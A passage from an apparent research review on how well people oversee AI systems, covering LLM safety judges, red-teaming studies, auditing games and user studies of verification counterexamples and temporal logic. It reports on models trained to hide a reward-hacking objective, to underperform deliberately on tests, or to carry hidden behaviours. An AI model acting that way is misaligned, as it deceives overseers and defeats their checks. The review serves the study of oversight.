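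Other checks came out much worse. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) used three judge models on about 280,000 responses, and all three gave the same label to only about 22% of them. Three judges choosing between the two labels at random would all agree 25% of the time. Two of the judges were small models, so the result is partly a warning about using small models as judges. Performance also varies by subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that judges recognise explicit harm, such as violence, better than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance.

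A good result for one judge on one behaviour is therefore weak evidence about other judges or behaviours, and anyone who relies on a rate should first check the judge's verdicts by hand on the behaviour in question. In interviews for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), most practitioners considered human judgement more trustworthy. But the field lacks standards for choosing human judges and designing their task.

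People who favour red teaming can reply that a reader can still check the transcript and overrule the judge. This works for false alarms, but it doesn't help much with failures the judge missed, because those transcripts are ranked at the bottom of the list, where few people will look.

Long transcripts add to the problem. Slater and colleagues allowed each auditor 60 turns, and two of the transcripts were too long for one of their judge models to process. A person with hundreds of transcripts per model will probably read mostly summaries.

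### Finding a planted flaw

Seeing a failure is easier than working out the flaw behind it. To test whether people can identify the flaw, researchers plant one themselves so that they know the right answer.

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network to make 12 specific mistakes, such as labelling a picture that contains a fork as a cicada. Nine tools then generated images meant to reveal what triggers each mistake. Participants looked at the images and tried to pick each trigger from eight options, so guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. The study had 1,000 participants, with 100 for each tool and another 100 who saw the images from all nine.

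People identified the trigger 49% of the time with the best single tool. Seeing the output of all nine tools helped slightly more, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Four of the triggers were styles that changed the whole picture, such as wood grain or elephant skin, and no tool reliably helped people recognise them.

Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) ran a follow-up, *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*. One entry set a new record. Two of the five entries correctly named all four secret triggers, but the style triggers remained hard to identify.

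In 2023, about half the answers were wrong even with the best tool and the right option listed. An overseer normally has no list of options. Casper and colleagues add that real flaws may be harder to find than planted ones, because networks learn planted triggers unusually strongly.

The equivalent experiment for language models is the auditing game. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a reward-hacking objective and conceal it. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it. In *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues contrast this result with a game by Taylor and colleagues, in which auditors who could study only the models' outputs couldn't identify the models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

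The first game is encouraging, because the teams detected something the model had learned to hide. But four teams are a small sample, and the same people can't play again once they know the answer. The teams also used auditing tools, so their success doesn't show that reading transcripts would have been enough.

Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human teams with an AI investigator. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and let the investigator examine each model 16 times. An attempt succeeded if any of up to ten guesses was correct. With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time. When it could also read summaries of 50 Petri transcripts, chosen for their high scores, its success rate fell to 30.9%.

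| Hidden behaviour | Found with chat alone | Found with Petri summaries as well |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with users even when they are wrong | 17 of 64 | 41 of 64 |
| Withholds information to protect animals | 60 of 64 | 37 of 64 |

The summaries helped when Petri's scenarios happened to bring out the behaviour, but otherwise they distracted the investigator. In runs with the summaries, the investigator questioned the target only about a third as often, and in half of those runs it asked about ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. In another case, the summaries correctly described a model that grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, but the investigator mistook this for sycophancy.

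The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and people might read the same summaries more critically. Still, the experiment shows how selected examples can narrow a search, and they would probably do the same for a reader with limited time.

### Reports that people approve without editing

Park and colleagues asked 71 students, most of them new to red teaming, to find failures in a shopping assistant. Each student worked for 12 minutes without help and 12 minutes with AI agents that suggested messages, flagged possible failures and drafted the report. About half the students started without help, and the rest started with the agents.

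| | Without AI help | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent to the assistant | 248 | 310 |
| Messages that succeeded in causing a failure | 11 | 51 |
| Replies that students rated high or critical in severity | 35 | 133 |
| Median length of a report | 16 words | 52 words |

The average success rate per student rose from 4.0% to 14.2%. With help, 30 students did better and 6 did worse, while 35 had no success with or without it.

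The AI agent that looked for failures flagged 275 of the 310 exchanges, far more than the 51 successes. Both numbers can be right, because a message may miss its target but bring out some other failure. Some students complained of false alarms, but the students still entered the same type of failure as the agent in 264 of the 275 cases. They had access to a draft for 160 reports and submitted 150 of these without changing anything. One student said of working with the AI, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it".

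This weakens the argument from context. If people are valuable because they can judge whether a reply is harmful to a particular customer, they lose much of that value when they approve an AI system's judgement after reading little or none of it. However, students in a 12-minute classroom exercise had little reason to be careful, and someone responsible for a real product may check more.

Park and colleagues also interviewed four practitioners who evaluate AI systems in online commerce. Besides a list of failures, they wanted to know what the auditors had tested and how each finding came about, and to repeat a successful attack after a repair to see if it still worked. The cart's engineers can make this last check by rerunning the verifier. But a language model may answer the same message differently each time, so one failed repeat of the attack is weak evidence that a repair worked. Gupta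 and colleagues found that scenarios with middling scores were especially unstable over five repetitions.

### Failures without a stated requirement

A reader of "dock, aisle, crash" knows which requirement the cart broke, but a transcript in which a model reports its employer doesn't come with a stated requirement. Anthropic considers such reports generally inappropriate for current systems, which often misunderstand their situation, but accepts that they could in principle prevent serious harm. Two overseers could therefore disagree about whether the transcript shows a failure.

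People who favour red teaming see this openness as partly an advantage, because an auditor can notice behaviour that nobody thought to prohibit. Petri's exploratory audits are meant to find such behaviour. Once a behaviour is found, a researcher can describe it precisely and measure it with Bloom, and Gupta and colleagues ask users to cite the Bloom configuration with every result. The description is still in English, though, and leaves room for interpretation. One reason Claude Opus 4.1 and the human scorers disagreed sharply about some transcripts was that they interpreted borderline behaviour differently.

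## Whether smaller counterexamples are easier to understand

Park and colleagues gave their red-teaming tools to 71 students and counted what the students did with them. Developers of verification tools have seldom tested their output on people in this way. Han and colleagues expected a short list of traces to make a violation easier to analyse, and most later work on subsystems and commands measures size and running time. Their expectation is reasonable, since two million traces are too many to read, but a counterexample can also lose useful information as it shrinks. Only tests with readers can show when that happens.

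### Five criteria for useful evidence

Andrés, D'Argenio and van Rossum (2009), in *Significant Diagnostic Counterexamples in Probabilistic Model Checking*, doubted that the most probable traces are always the most informative. In their example, a small Markov chain, a run goes left with probability 0.4 and right with probability 0.6. Both branches end in failure, but a run can first wait in a branch for any number of steps. At each step it moves on with probability 0.5 on the left and 0.01 on the right. The property being checked limits the probability of failure to 0.5, but the chain fails with probability 1.

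The six most probable traces all go left and differ only in how long they wait. The most probable trace on the right comes seventh, with probability 0.006, because the right branch spreads its total probability of 0.6 over a huge number of long traces. An engineer who started at the top of the list would try to repair the left branch, which can't work because the right branch alone breaks the limit. Even the smallest set of traces whose total probability exceeds the limit has 26 members.

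Andrés and colleagues therefore sort the traces into groups and propose five criteria for a useful grouping:

- similarity: traces in the same group provide similar debugging information;
- originality: different groups provide different information;
- accuracy: more probable groups show behaviour that is more likely to contain errors;
- significance: the probability of each group is as close as possible to the limit;
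- finiteness: there are finitely many groups.

Their method puts two traces in the same group if they differ only in what happens inside loops. The example then has two groups, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and the right branch comes first. For the delivery cart, one group would contain every crash in the aisle (0.110) and the other every crash in the corridor (0.024). The user sees the most probable trace from each group, so "dock, aisle, crash" would represent all the aisle crashes.

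Anyone can check significance and finiteness by calculation. The other criteria depend on what an engineer learns from a group or where the errors are, and Andrés and colleagues defend their grouping with examples and arguments. If a model consists mostly of one big loop, for instance, their method may return a single group with probability 1, which they argue suggests a forgotten exit from the loop. An engineer might see that at once or might find the result uninformative, but Andrés and colleagues didn't test the method with engineers.

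Danas, Nelson and colleagues described their work in *User Studies of Principled Model Finder Output* (2017) as the first effort to evaluate minimal output and two related forms on users. They handed out well over a hundred short surveys at a conference full of suitable experts but got only two replies, so they recruited students and crowd workers instead.

### A fix for self-loops only

The students used Alloy, a tool that searches for examples, up to a chosen size, that satisfy a model written as logical constraints. It can also search for counterexamples to a property. Each counterexample is a small diagram of objects and the links between them, and Alloy picks arbitrarily among the possible ones.

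In an upper-level logic course at Brown University, students modelled reference counting, a way for a program to reclaim memory. The program counts the references to each memory cell and frees the cell when its count reaches zero. If two cells refer to each other, neither count reaches zero, so the program keeps both cells even when it can no longer reach them. This violates the requirement that every unreachable cell is eventually freed. The students had to study counterexamples to this requirement and add a constraint that would prevent the failures. The correct constraint bans all cycles of references, whatever their length.

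One group saw only minimal counterexamples, from which no fact can be removed, and the other saw only maximal ones, which contain as many facts as the size limit allows. Students in either group could go back to Alloy's ordinary output.

| | Minimal | Maximal |
|---|---|---|
| Students at the start | 35 | 25 |
| Went back to ordinary output | 28 | 10 |
| Stayed and banned all cycles | 3 | 2 |
| Stayed and banned only self-loops | 3 | 5 |
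| Stayed and proposed something irrelevant | 1 | 8 |

A self-loop is a cell that refers to itself, the smallest possible cycle. The minimal counterexamples focused attention entirely on self-loops, so it was natural for a student to ban only those. That constraint rules out every failure the student has seen, but two cells that refer to each other still cause the same problem. The tool had removed everything the violation didn't need, including any sign that longer cycles exist. The cart's smallest subsystem, which omits the corridor, could mislead an engineer in much the same way.

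The larger counterexamples contained longer cycles, but most of the students who stayed with them also missed the point. Danas and colleagues suspect that the way the counterexamples were drawn was to blame. The first maximal counterexample had cycles of two and three cells, but its three self-loops stood out. Alloy drew the two-cell cycle as a single line with a small arrowhead at each end, and a reader had to follow several arrows to notice the three-cell cycle.

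The dropouts make it impossible to say which form worked better. Those who stayed may have been more patient or more able than those who left, so comparing 3 out of 7 with 2 out of 15 could be misleading. Counting everyone who started, 9% of the minimal group and 8% of the maximal group found the right constraint with the output they were supposed to use. The experiment also can't show that minimal counterexamples are worse than arbitrary ones, because no group used ordinary output throughout.

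The dropouts still indicate what people will tolerate, which matters because even good output can't help people who switch it off. Four-fifths of the minimal group abandoned the output, compared with two-fifths of the maximal group, and many students in the lab said the special output frustrated them.

Danas's thesis, *User Evaluation Framework for Model Finding Research* (2016), reports a series of studies with crowd workers in which minimal counterexamples helped in some specific cases and did harm in others. In *The Human in Formal Methods*, Krishnamurthi and Nelson look back on the 2017 experiments and conclude that minimal output is intuitively appealing but doesn't necessarily help people understand a system.

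### Fewer highlighted constraints

A tool can also shorten an explanation by pointing to fewer parts of the model. If Alloy finds no example, the constraints contradict each other, and it can highlight an *unsatisfiable core*, a subset of the constraints that is already contradictory. *Provenance* explains why a particular fact is true or false in a single example by highlighting the constraints that force it, given the rest of the example, so it can be shorter than a core.

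Danas and colleagues compared the two with a puzzle about a club for cats. The members are exactly the "connections" of a cat called Kitty Bacon (his friends, their friends and so on). Kitty Bacon can never join his own club because of how the model defines connections and because no cat can be its own friend. Students had to explain why he was excluded and choose one of three edits to the model, or none. The best edit adds Kitty Bacon to the definition of the club, because the other two change rules that matter elsewhere.

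The core highlighted all three rules. Provenance gave two answers, one with the connections rule and the club rule, the other with the club rule alone.

| Edit chosen | Core (28 students) | Provenance (35 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of the club (correct) | 22 | 23 |
| Definition of connections | 0 | 6 |
| Ban on being one's own friend | 1 | 0 |
| No edit | 5 | 6 |

The difference between the success rates, 79% and 66%, could easily be due to chance. The researchers had expected the more focused output to do better, and the six wrong edits to the definition of connections surprised them. They suspect that the "unnecessary" third highlight made students think about the whole model and notice what a careless edit would break. The highlight also misled some students, since half of those who saw the core blamed the friendship rule in their explanations, compared with about a quarter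 of those who saw provenance.

Crowd workers did much better with provenance. They received two simpler models, an address book and a grade book, as logic puzzles in plain English. After training, they saw a forbidden situation and had to name the constraint that ruled it out. The results cover only the 192 of the 320 workers who scored well enough in training.

| Puzzle | Correct with core | Correct with provenance |
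|---|---|---|
| Address book | 9 of 49 (18%) | 25 of 46 (54%) |
| Grade book | 23 of 53 (43%) | 32 of 44 (73%) |

Both differences are statistically significant. They may not contradict the student results, because the workers had a different task. Having fewer candidates makes it easier to name the responsible constraint, but choosing a repair also requires knowing what else the repair would affect, and a longer explanation can contain that information. This is only one possible reading, because the puzzles, the language and the participants also differed.

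Short explanations can also fail. For the address book, provenance highlighted only one constraint, yet 21 of the 46 workers chose a different one. Some of their comments indicate that they chose it because they thought it was at fault, not because they suspected a trick.

### Examples that break a rule

Defenders of causal accounts want readers to see successful runs alongside failing ones. Dyer, Nelson and colleagues (2022) tested a related idea in *Applying Cognitive Principles to Model-Finding Output*. They hid a model's rules from participants and showed them diagrams of examples. Some participants saw only valid examples. Others also saw examples clearly labelled "invalid", each of which broke exactly one of the rules participants had to discover. All participants then sorted eight new examples into valid and invalid.

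These invalid examples aren't counterexamples, because the researchers weren't checking any property. But like the participants, an overseer with a handful of failing runs has to work out a general rule from a few cases.

The team recruited 848 people online and tried seven displays, with about 30 people per display for each puzzle after removing careless responses. In the simplest comparison, both groups saw one example at a time, and in one group every third example was invalid:

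| Puzzle | Score with valid examples only | Score with some invalid examples |
|---|---|---|
| Imaginary creatures singing at a meal | 69% | 77% |
| The same creatures cooking a family dinner | 69% | 84% |
| A spaceship's route between stations | 72% | 76% |

Only the difference for the family dinner was statistically significant, though the others were in the same direction. Showing three or six valid examples at once made no difference. No display helped people pick the true rules from a list, so the benefit was limited to judging new cases.

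The first two puzzles are logically identical. Dyer and colleagues took one model and replaced "is singing to" with "is the parent of". They suggest that people already expect a creature not to be its own ancestor, while two creatures could easily sing to each other. Any formal measure of size gives these two puzzles the same value, so it can't explain why people understood one better than the other.

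Another display let people switch between an invalid example and a very similar valid one. This resembles the method of Groce and colleagues, which pairs a failing run with the closest passing run. People who used the switch did worse than the baseline group on the singing puzzle, significantly so on their second attempt. They had the best scores on the more complicated spaceship puzzle, but the differences between displays on that puzzle were small enough to be due to chance.

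To see how people use invalid examples, Dyer and colleagues also asked students with Alloy experience to think aloud, and got usable recordings from six. The students typically guessed a rule from an invalid example and then checked that no valid example broke it. The two who had the switch found rules faster and with little frustration, even in a large puzzle about a town. Two others saw valid and invalid examples side by side that weren't closely matched. They wrongly assumed that each group illustrated one rule, and one of them spent nearly an hour on the town puzzle without getting very far.

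The positions of the objects in the diagrams had no meaning, and the researchers kept the layouts as similar as possible from one diagram to the next. Even so, 50 of about 650 online participants inferred a rule from the positions. One concluded that creatures at the bottom of the picture couldn't sing to those at the top. Designers who draw a counterexample therefore have to consider how readers will interpret features that have no meaning.

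### Marking the important parts

A tool can keep the whole counterexample and mark the parts that matter, instead of deleting the rest. Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues (2023) tried this at Bosch in *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation*. Thirteen engineers with some knowledge of formal methods looked for mistakes in car systems whose component requirements should together guarantee a requirement for the whole system.

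The engineers first worked on an airbag system using the model checker's raw output, which consisted of a long formula and a list of values at each step. They then watched a video about the new tool and worked on a power-steering system using the tool's explanation. This explanation listed the conflicting requirements and their components, restated the requirements in structured English, marked the faulty step in the trace, and described the value that should have appeared there.

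| | Raw output | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Said the output was easy to understand | 6 of 13 | 12 of 13 |
| Identified both faulty components | 8 | 10 |
| Identified all the conflicting requirements | 4 | 9 |
| Gave the correct reason | 4 | 11 |
| Proposed a correct fix | 4 | 9 |

The first row reports opinions, and the other rows report performance. The rows about components and requirements are weak evidence of understanding, because the explanation contained those answers and an engineer could copy them. A correct fix is better evidence, because the explanation didn't suggest one.

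Without a control group, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the explanation. The engineers had already practised on one system, and they knew that the researchers had developed the tool. But the second system was harder, and the researchers had highlighted the conflicting requirements in the raw output, which should have reduced the tool's advantage. Even if the whole improvement is real, Kaleeswaran and colleagues changed several things at once, so the experiment doesn't show which helped.

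All 13 engineers agreed that such explanations help them understand inconsistencies, but only four said they were likely to use the tool in their own projects. Five were doubtful or opposed, and four had no opinion. Most objections were that it didn't fit their existing processes and tools.

Horak, Coenen and colleagues (2021) give the reader more control in *Visual Analysis of Hyperproperties for Understanding Model Checking Results*. A hyperproperty is a requirement that compares several runs, such as "changing a secret must not change what outsiders can see". A counterexample to this requirement is a pair of runs that the reader has to compare step by step. The raw output has 140 lines even for a small controller that shares a resource between two processes.

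The HyperVis tool displays the formula, a state diagram, a table of values, a timeline and a short text. It draws true and false as filled and hollow squares, which makes patterns easier to see than in columns of ones and zeros. An algorithm finds a minimal set of values that caused the violation, and the user can highlight these values in every view or hide everything else. In a test on a circuit that connects electronic components, the table had 680 columns, and the filters reduced it to the one output that differed between the runs. The user could bring back the other columns by pressing a button, whereas the students given minimal counterexamples never saw the longer cycles.

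Six people with good knowledge of model checking tried HyperVis on three examples, the largest with 29 steps and 50 variables. All six found every violation, but Horak and colleagues didn't test anyone on the same examples with raw output, so it's unclear how much the tool helped. All the participants valued the highlighting of causes, and one called it "extremely important". They disagreed about the other features. For example, most liked the written explanation, but one preferred to work from the other views.

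### Which features have support

The studies give separate answers about what people preferred and how well they performed:

| Feature | Preference | Measured performance |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal counterexamples | Most students abandoned them | Too few students stayed for a fair comparison |
| Fewer highlighted constraints | Not measured | Better for naming the responsible constraint, no clear difference for choosing a repair |
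| Several valid examples at once | Not measured | No difference |
| Some invalid examples, with labels | Students who thought aloud used them to form and check guesses | Better at judging new cases in one puzzle of three |
| A matched valid and invalid pair | Little frustration, but only two students | Worse on one simple puzzle, possibly better on a harder one |
| Marked steps with text | Strongly positive | More correct fixes, but no control group |
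| Linked views with highlighting | Positive among six experts | No comparison |

The strongest evidence is for giving a short explanation to someone who needs to find the responsible rule. A controlled experiment also provides some support for labelled contrasts. Highlighting parts of a complete counterexample is promising, mainly because it can direct attention without hiding the context, but the evidence for it is mostly opinion. None of this evidence supports minimality as a general rule for what to show people.

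These studies left many of the proposals from earlier sections untested. None compared counterexamples with the fewest traces to those with the fewest states or commands, or tried regular expressions, small decision trees or the loop-based groups that Andrés and colleagues proposed. Participants also saw no probabilities, so the results can't show how people would read a critical subsystem.

The participants worked on memory management, puzzles, car components and circuits, and none of them judged a learned policy. People had written the rules in these tasks, so someone who understood the fault could correct a particular line. An overseer who gets a counterexample for a neural network has no such line to correct and may have to decide whether to retrain the policy, restrict it or change the requirement.

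## Whether people understand the property that was violated

An overseer has to know what the requirement means to choose between retraining a policy, restricting it and changing the requirement. A counterexample explains a failure only relative to a property, so someone who misunderstands the property will also misunderstand the failure.

Suppose the delivery cart has to obey the rule "whenever a pedestrian appears, the cart later stops". In linear temporal logic, a standard notation for requirements on runs, the rule is

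G(pedestrian → F stop)

G means "at every step", F means "at this step or a later one", and the arrow means "if … then". A hurried reader might misread the rule as "if a pedestrian ever appears, the cart stops at some time", which is F pedestrian → F stop. Another might overlook the G, but without it the formula restricts the cart only if a pedestrian is there at the first step.

| Run | G(pedestrian → F stop) | F pedestrian → F stop | pedestrian → F stop |
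|---|---|---|---|
| The cart stops, then meets a pedestrian and never stops again | Violates | Satisfies | Satisfies |
| The cart drives for a while, then meets a pedestrian and never stops | Violates | Violates | Satisfies |
| The cart meets a pedestrian at the first step and never stops | Violates | Violates | Violates |

Only the top run distinguishes the rule from the misreading "if a pedestrian ever appears". An overseer who misreads the rule this way will see that the cart stopped in the top run, and may conclude that the verifier has a bug. The bottom run breaks the rule on every reading, so it wouldn't surprise anyone. A tool that looks for the shortest failing run could return the bottom one, and the overseer might respond by making the cart stop once at the start of each trip, which satisfies the misreading but leaves pedestrians in danger. As with the students who saw only self-loops,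 a minimal counterexample can leave a mistaken idea uncorrected.

Most tools do little to help people understand the property that was violated. In *Computer Says No*, Wickström (2025) writes that when a test of a web application fails, the user gets "false", perhaps with a trace, and ends up "staring at the specification alongside the trace".

### Common misreadings of temporal logic

At a research talk on robot planning, two people noticed a mistake in the speaker's introduction to temporal logic that the speaker and the rest of the audience missed. They went on to study how common such mistakes are. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) collected questions and answers from 90 students, then tested the most revealing questions on 57 more students, 29 researchers who had used the logic before, and 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud.

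| Group | Wrong when putting a formula into English | Wrong when writing a formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |

The most common error in writing formulas was leaving out a G, as in the right-hand column of the cart's table. In reading them, the word "until" caused the most trouble. The formula "stopped U clear" requires the cart to stay stopped until the path is clear, and it also requires the path to clear eventually. Half of the 57 students and nine of the 11 who thought aloud missed the second requirement. If the path never clears and the cart waits forever, the verifier will report a violation, but these readers would think the cart had behaved correctly.

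Experts make such mistakes too. *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* (Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) surveyed people at a symposium on temporal logic for AI and several classes of students. Asked to write "red is on exactly once", 14 respondents wrote a formula that means only that red is on at some point and never again after that, which allows red to flash any number of times beforehand.

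This survey also included a task closer to reading a counterexample, in which people saw a run and a formula and decided whether the run satisfied the formula.

| Group | Wrong when matching a run to a formula | Wrong when describing a formula | Wrong when writing a formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symposium researchers | 8% | 20% | 34% |
| Students on a planning course, 2024 | 3% | 16% | 25% |
| Students new to temporal logic | 20% | 39% | 63% |

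The groups answered different questions, so the rows can't be compared with each other. Within each row, matching a run was the easiest task. This favours counterexamples, because an overseer who receives one has a particular run to consider. Part of the gap comes from guessing, though, since a guess on a yes-or-no question is right half the time.

Teaching may help. Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2025) built an automated tutor from the catalogue of errors, which they describe in *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic*. But an overseer who reads only one formula a month is unlikely to take a course first.

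### Judging everything a specification allows

Besides understanding a violated property, an overseer has to judge whether the whole specification would prevent the system from behaving badly. Many researchers have assumed that people can do this by reading the specification. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that called temporal-logic specifications interpretable or made similar claims. None had tested the claim on people other than the authors.

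Siu and colleagues tested this with 62 adults, some from formal-methods research groups and others from the general public. Participants saw a map for a simple game of capture the flag and a specification written in signal temporal logic, which can express time windows and numerical comparisons. The blue player could follow any plan the specification allowed. Participants had to say whether blue was certain to win, could lose, or had no plan that met the specification. Each person judged 30 cases.

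Average accuracy was 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing among three answers would give about 33%. Half the specifications did guarantee a win, so a person who approved all of them would have scored about 50%.

Participants tended to err in a dangerous direction, since they were usually right about specifications that guaranteed a win and usually wrong about those that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suspect that many people stopped looking once they had found one winning plan. Participants more familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher, but the 13 who knew the field best were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong.

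Every participant worked with formulas, indented English text and decision trees, with the format changing from case to case. People preferred the English, but the format made no significant difference to accuracy. Translating symbols into words may therefore not solve the problem, because the difficulty was in working out what the rules permit, which participants had to do in every format.

The obvious remedy is to make people work through examples. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in a follow-up also called *STL*, asked 55 participants to judge ten specifications each in a similar game, this time with only two answers, "always wins" or "could lose". A control group just answered, while two other groups first had to draw runs on the map. They had to draw three winning runs that obeyed the specification to approve it, or one losing run that obeyed it to reject it. Such a losing run is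 a counterexample to the claim that the specification guarantees a win. In one of these two groups, the software checked each run against the specification.

| Condition | Average accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No drawing | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy could easily be due to chance. The overall average was 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. Random guessing would score 50% here, so the result isn't clearly better than the 45% in the earlier study. These figures exclude eight people who gave up.

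Drawing runs didn't guarantee that people understood the rules. In the group without feedback, 34% of the runs broke the specification. Drawing correct runs didn't guarantee a correct judgement either. When a specification allowed a loss, people who wrongly approved it were more likely to have drawn runs that obeyed it. Three winning runs are often easy to find, but they don't rule out a losing run that nobody drew. One participant took a better approach and imagined a "suicidal" robot that was trying to get caught. Hurley and colleagues suggest having the machine find such edge cases and show them to people automatically.

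### Choosing a formula by judging cases

A tool called PICK does something close to this. In 2026, Prasad, Austen and colleagues, in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, built it for people who ask a language model to turn an English description into a formula and can't tell whether the result is right. It works in a loop:

1. The language model produces several candidate formulas, typically about four.
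2. The tool looks for concrete cases that some candidates allow and others forbid, and shows the user two at a time.
3. The user accepts or rejects each case, or answers "unsure".
4. Every candidate that disagrees with an answer gets a vote against it, and two such votes eliminate it.
5. The loop ends when one candidate is left with enough accepted cases in its favour, or when none is left.

The tool might take the three readings of the cart's rule as candidates and show the user a run in which the cart stops, then meets a pedestrian and never stops again. Rejecting this run counts as a vote against both misreadings, and the user doesn't have to read a formula. Rejecting the run in which the cart drives for a while, meets a pedestrian and never stops then eliminates the version without the G. Rejecting another run like the first would eliminate "if a pedestrian ever appears". The user must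 also accept some runs, such as one in which the cart meets a pedestrian and then stops, because eliminating the other candidates isn't enough to select the one that remains.

Prasad and colleagues tested the idea on crowd workers with programming experience. In one experiment the candidates were regular expressions, used here to describe which strings of characters a program should accept. In another they were access-control policies, which determine who may do what with a document or a server. Each experiment had three groups of 50 participants. The control group chose directly from the list of candidates. The other two groups judged cases, one with the list visible and one with it hidden.

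| Task | Chose from the list | Judged cases, list visible | Judged cases, list hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strings with a "b" in every even position | 22% | 60%* | 72%* |
| 24-hour times | 62% | 66% | 84%* |
| Calendar dates (no correct candidate) | 26% | 70%* | 66%* |
| Variable names | 50% | 58% | 58% |
| Access to accounting documents | 40% | 66%* | 70%* |
| Access to a gradebook | 46% | 68%* | 66% |
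| Access to servers and firewalls | 46% | 60% | 64% |

\* Significantly better than choosing from the list.

Participants who judged cases scored higher on every task, although several of the differences are too small to rule out chance. The largest gain was on the "b" task. In the control group, 19 of the 50 participants chose an expression that looks right but accepts only strings of even length. The string "aba" exposes the error, but few people think of it while reading the expression. Even among the 13 control participants who regularly used regular expressions, none got both this task and the dates task right.

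All the candidates for dates were wrong, so the correct outcome was to eliminate every one, and about two-thirds of the people who judged cases did so. But people who judged access-control cases were two to four times as likely as the control group to eliminate every candidate when one was correct. Some of the successes on dates may therefore reflect a general tendency to eliminate everything. For an overseer, rejecting a correct formula is still safer than accepting a wrong one, because an empty list prompts another attempt, while a wrong formula may go unnoticed for a long time.

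For temporal logic, Prasad and colleagues took three tasks from the two surveys by Greenman and colleagues. Their candidate formulas were the correct and incorrect ones that trained people had written in those surveys. Fifty crowd workers, who needed no knowledge of the logic, judged runs without seeing any formulas. Their judgments led to the correct formula in 56% of 150 attempts. The trained people had written a correct formula 43% of the time in one survey and 44% in the other.

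The trained people had to write a formula from scratch, while the novices only had to recognise the behaviour they wanted, and a correct candidate was always on the list. The result therefore doesn't show that novices with PICK understand temporal logic better than trained people. The novices' advantage also came mostly from one task, "red is on in exactly one state". The comparison was inconclusive on the task that used the cart's rule in different colours (whenever red is on, blue is on then or later), where one of the wrong candidates lacked the G.

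The task took users a moderate amount of work. Those who found the right formula judged a median of 8 runs with three candidate formulas, 16 with seven, and 14 with nine.

### Counterexamples as tests of the specification

A run that satisfies one formula and violates another is a counterexample to the claim that the two formulas mean the same thing. A verifier can find such runs by searching for them. Counterexamples can therefore reveal errors in a policy or in the specification, depending on which of them the overseer is willing to question.

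An ordinary counterexample can also show that a property is too strict. If the overseer finds nothing wrong with the failing run, the property may need to be loosened. For example, the cart may never have stopped because the pedestrian was behind a glass wall. It therefore makes sense to ask overseers whether the run is acceptable before explaining what caused it, because someone who has just read a convincing account of the fault may not think to question the property.

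A property that is too weak is harder to catch. Suppose an engineer writes "if a pedestrian ever appears, the cart stops at some time", and the policy stops once at the start of each trip and never again. The verifier will report that the property holds, so there will be no counterexample to examine. Greenman and colleagues point out more generally that if the system and the formula are wrong in the same way, no counterexample will correct the user's mistake. To find such errors, an overseer also has to see runs that satisfy the property, especially runs that a similar formula would forbid.

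This method depends on which similar formulas are compared. If every candidate contains the same error, no case will separate them, and the user can only notice that the remaining formula keeps allowing cases it should rule out. Lists of known misreadings help because a tool can add each one as a candidate even if the language model didn't propose it.

Asking people about cases may also make them less likely to approve whatever is on the screen. Siu and colleagues recommend showing people several specifications and asking which is valid, instead of showing one and asking whether it is valid. PICK follows that advice indirectly, but the experiments didn't measure whether its users were less inclined to approve.

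Most related tools have been tested even less with human users. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) uses a concrete case to choose between two candidate formulas, but a program that knew the right answer stood in for the user. In *Eliciting Specifications*, Allaham, Vempaty and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent ask clarifying questions before writing a specification, and a simulated developer answered them. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) examines how well test cases written by GPT-5 expose incorrect specifications in Alloy. Tests with a simulated user who always knows the answer can't measure how often a real user would misjudge a case or change their mind.

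Participants in the PICK experiments had an easier job than an overseer. The researchers gave them a clear description, and a correct answer existed, whereas an overseer may not have decided what the cart should do when a pedestrian appears and then leaves. The experiments did not involve a learned policy, and the researchers did not check whether participants could explain the formula they ended up with or use it to make sense of a failure.

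People can also read a limit on a probability in different ways. Suppose the cart's limit is "the probability of a crash is at most 0.12". If this covers the whole trip, the cart fails, because its crash probability is 0.134. If it covers each departure from the dock until the cart returns or the trip ends, the cart passes, because that probability is 0.11. No single run can separate these readings, since any run that ends in a crash is possible under both. To separate them, a tool would have to show people two whole systems with their probabilities and ask which is acceptable, and none of these experiments tried that.

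## Whether failure cases help people predict and correct a policy

An overseer who reads the cart's limit correctly still has to predict what the cart will do and decide what to change. No published study appears to have given people a verifier's counterexample or critical subsystem for a learned policy and tested whether they could predict the policy's behaviour or correct it. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and notes that even counterfactual explanations, which show what would have to change for an agent to act differently, are under-represented. The nearest evidence comes from studies that showed people other kinds of examples.

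### Spotting a faulty agent

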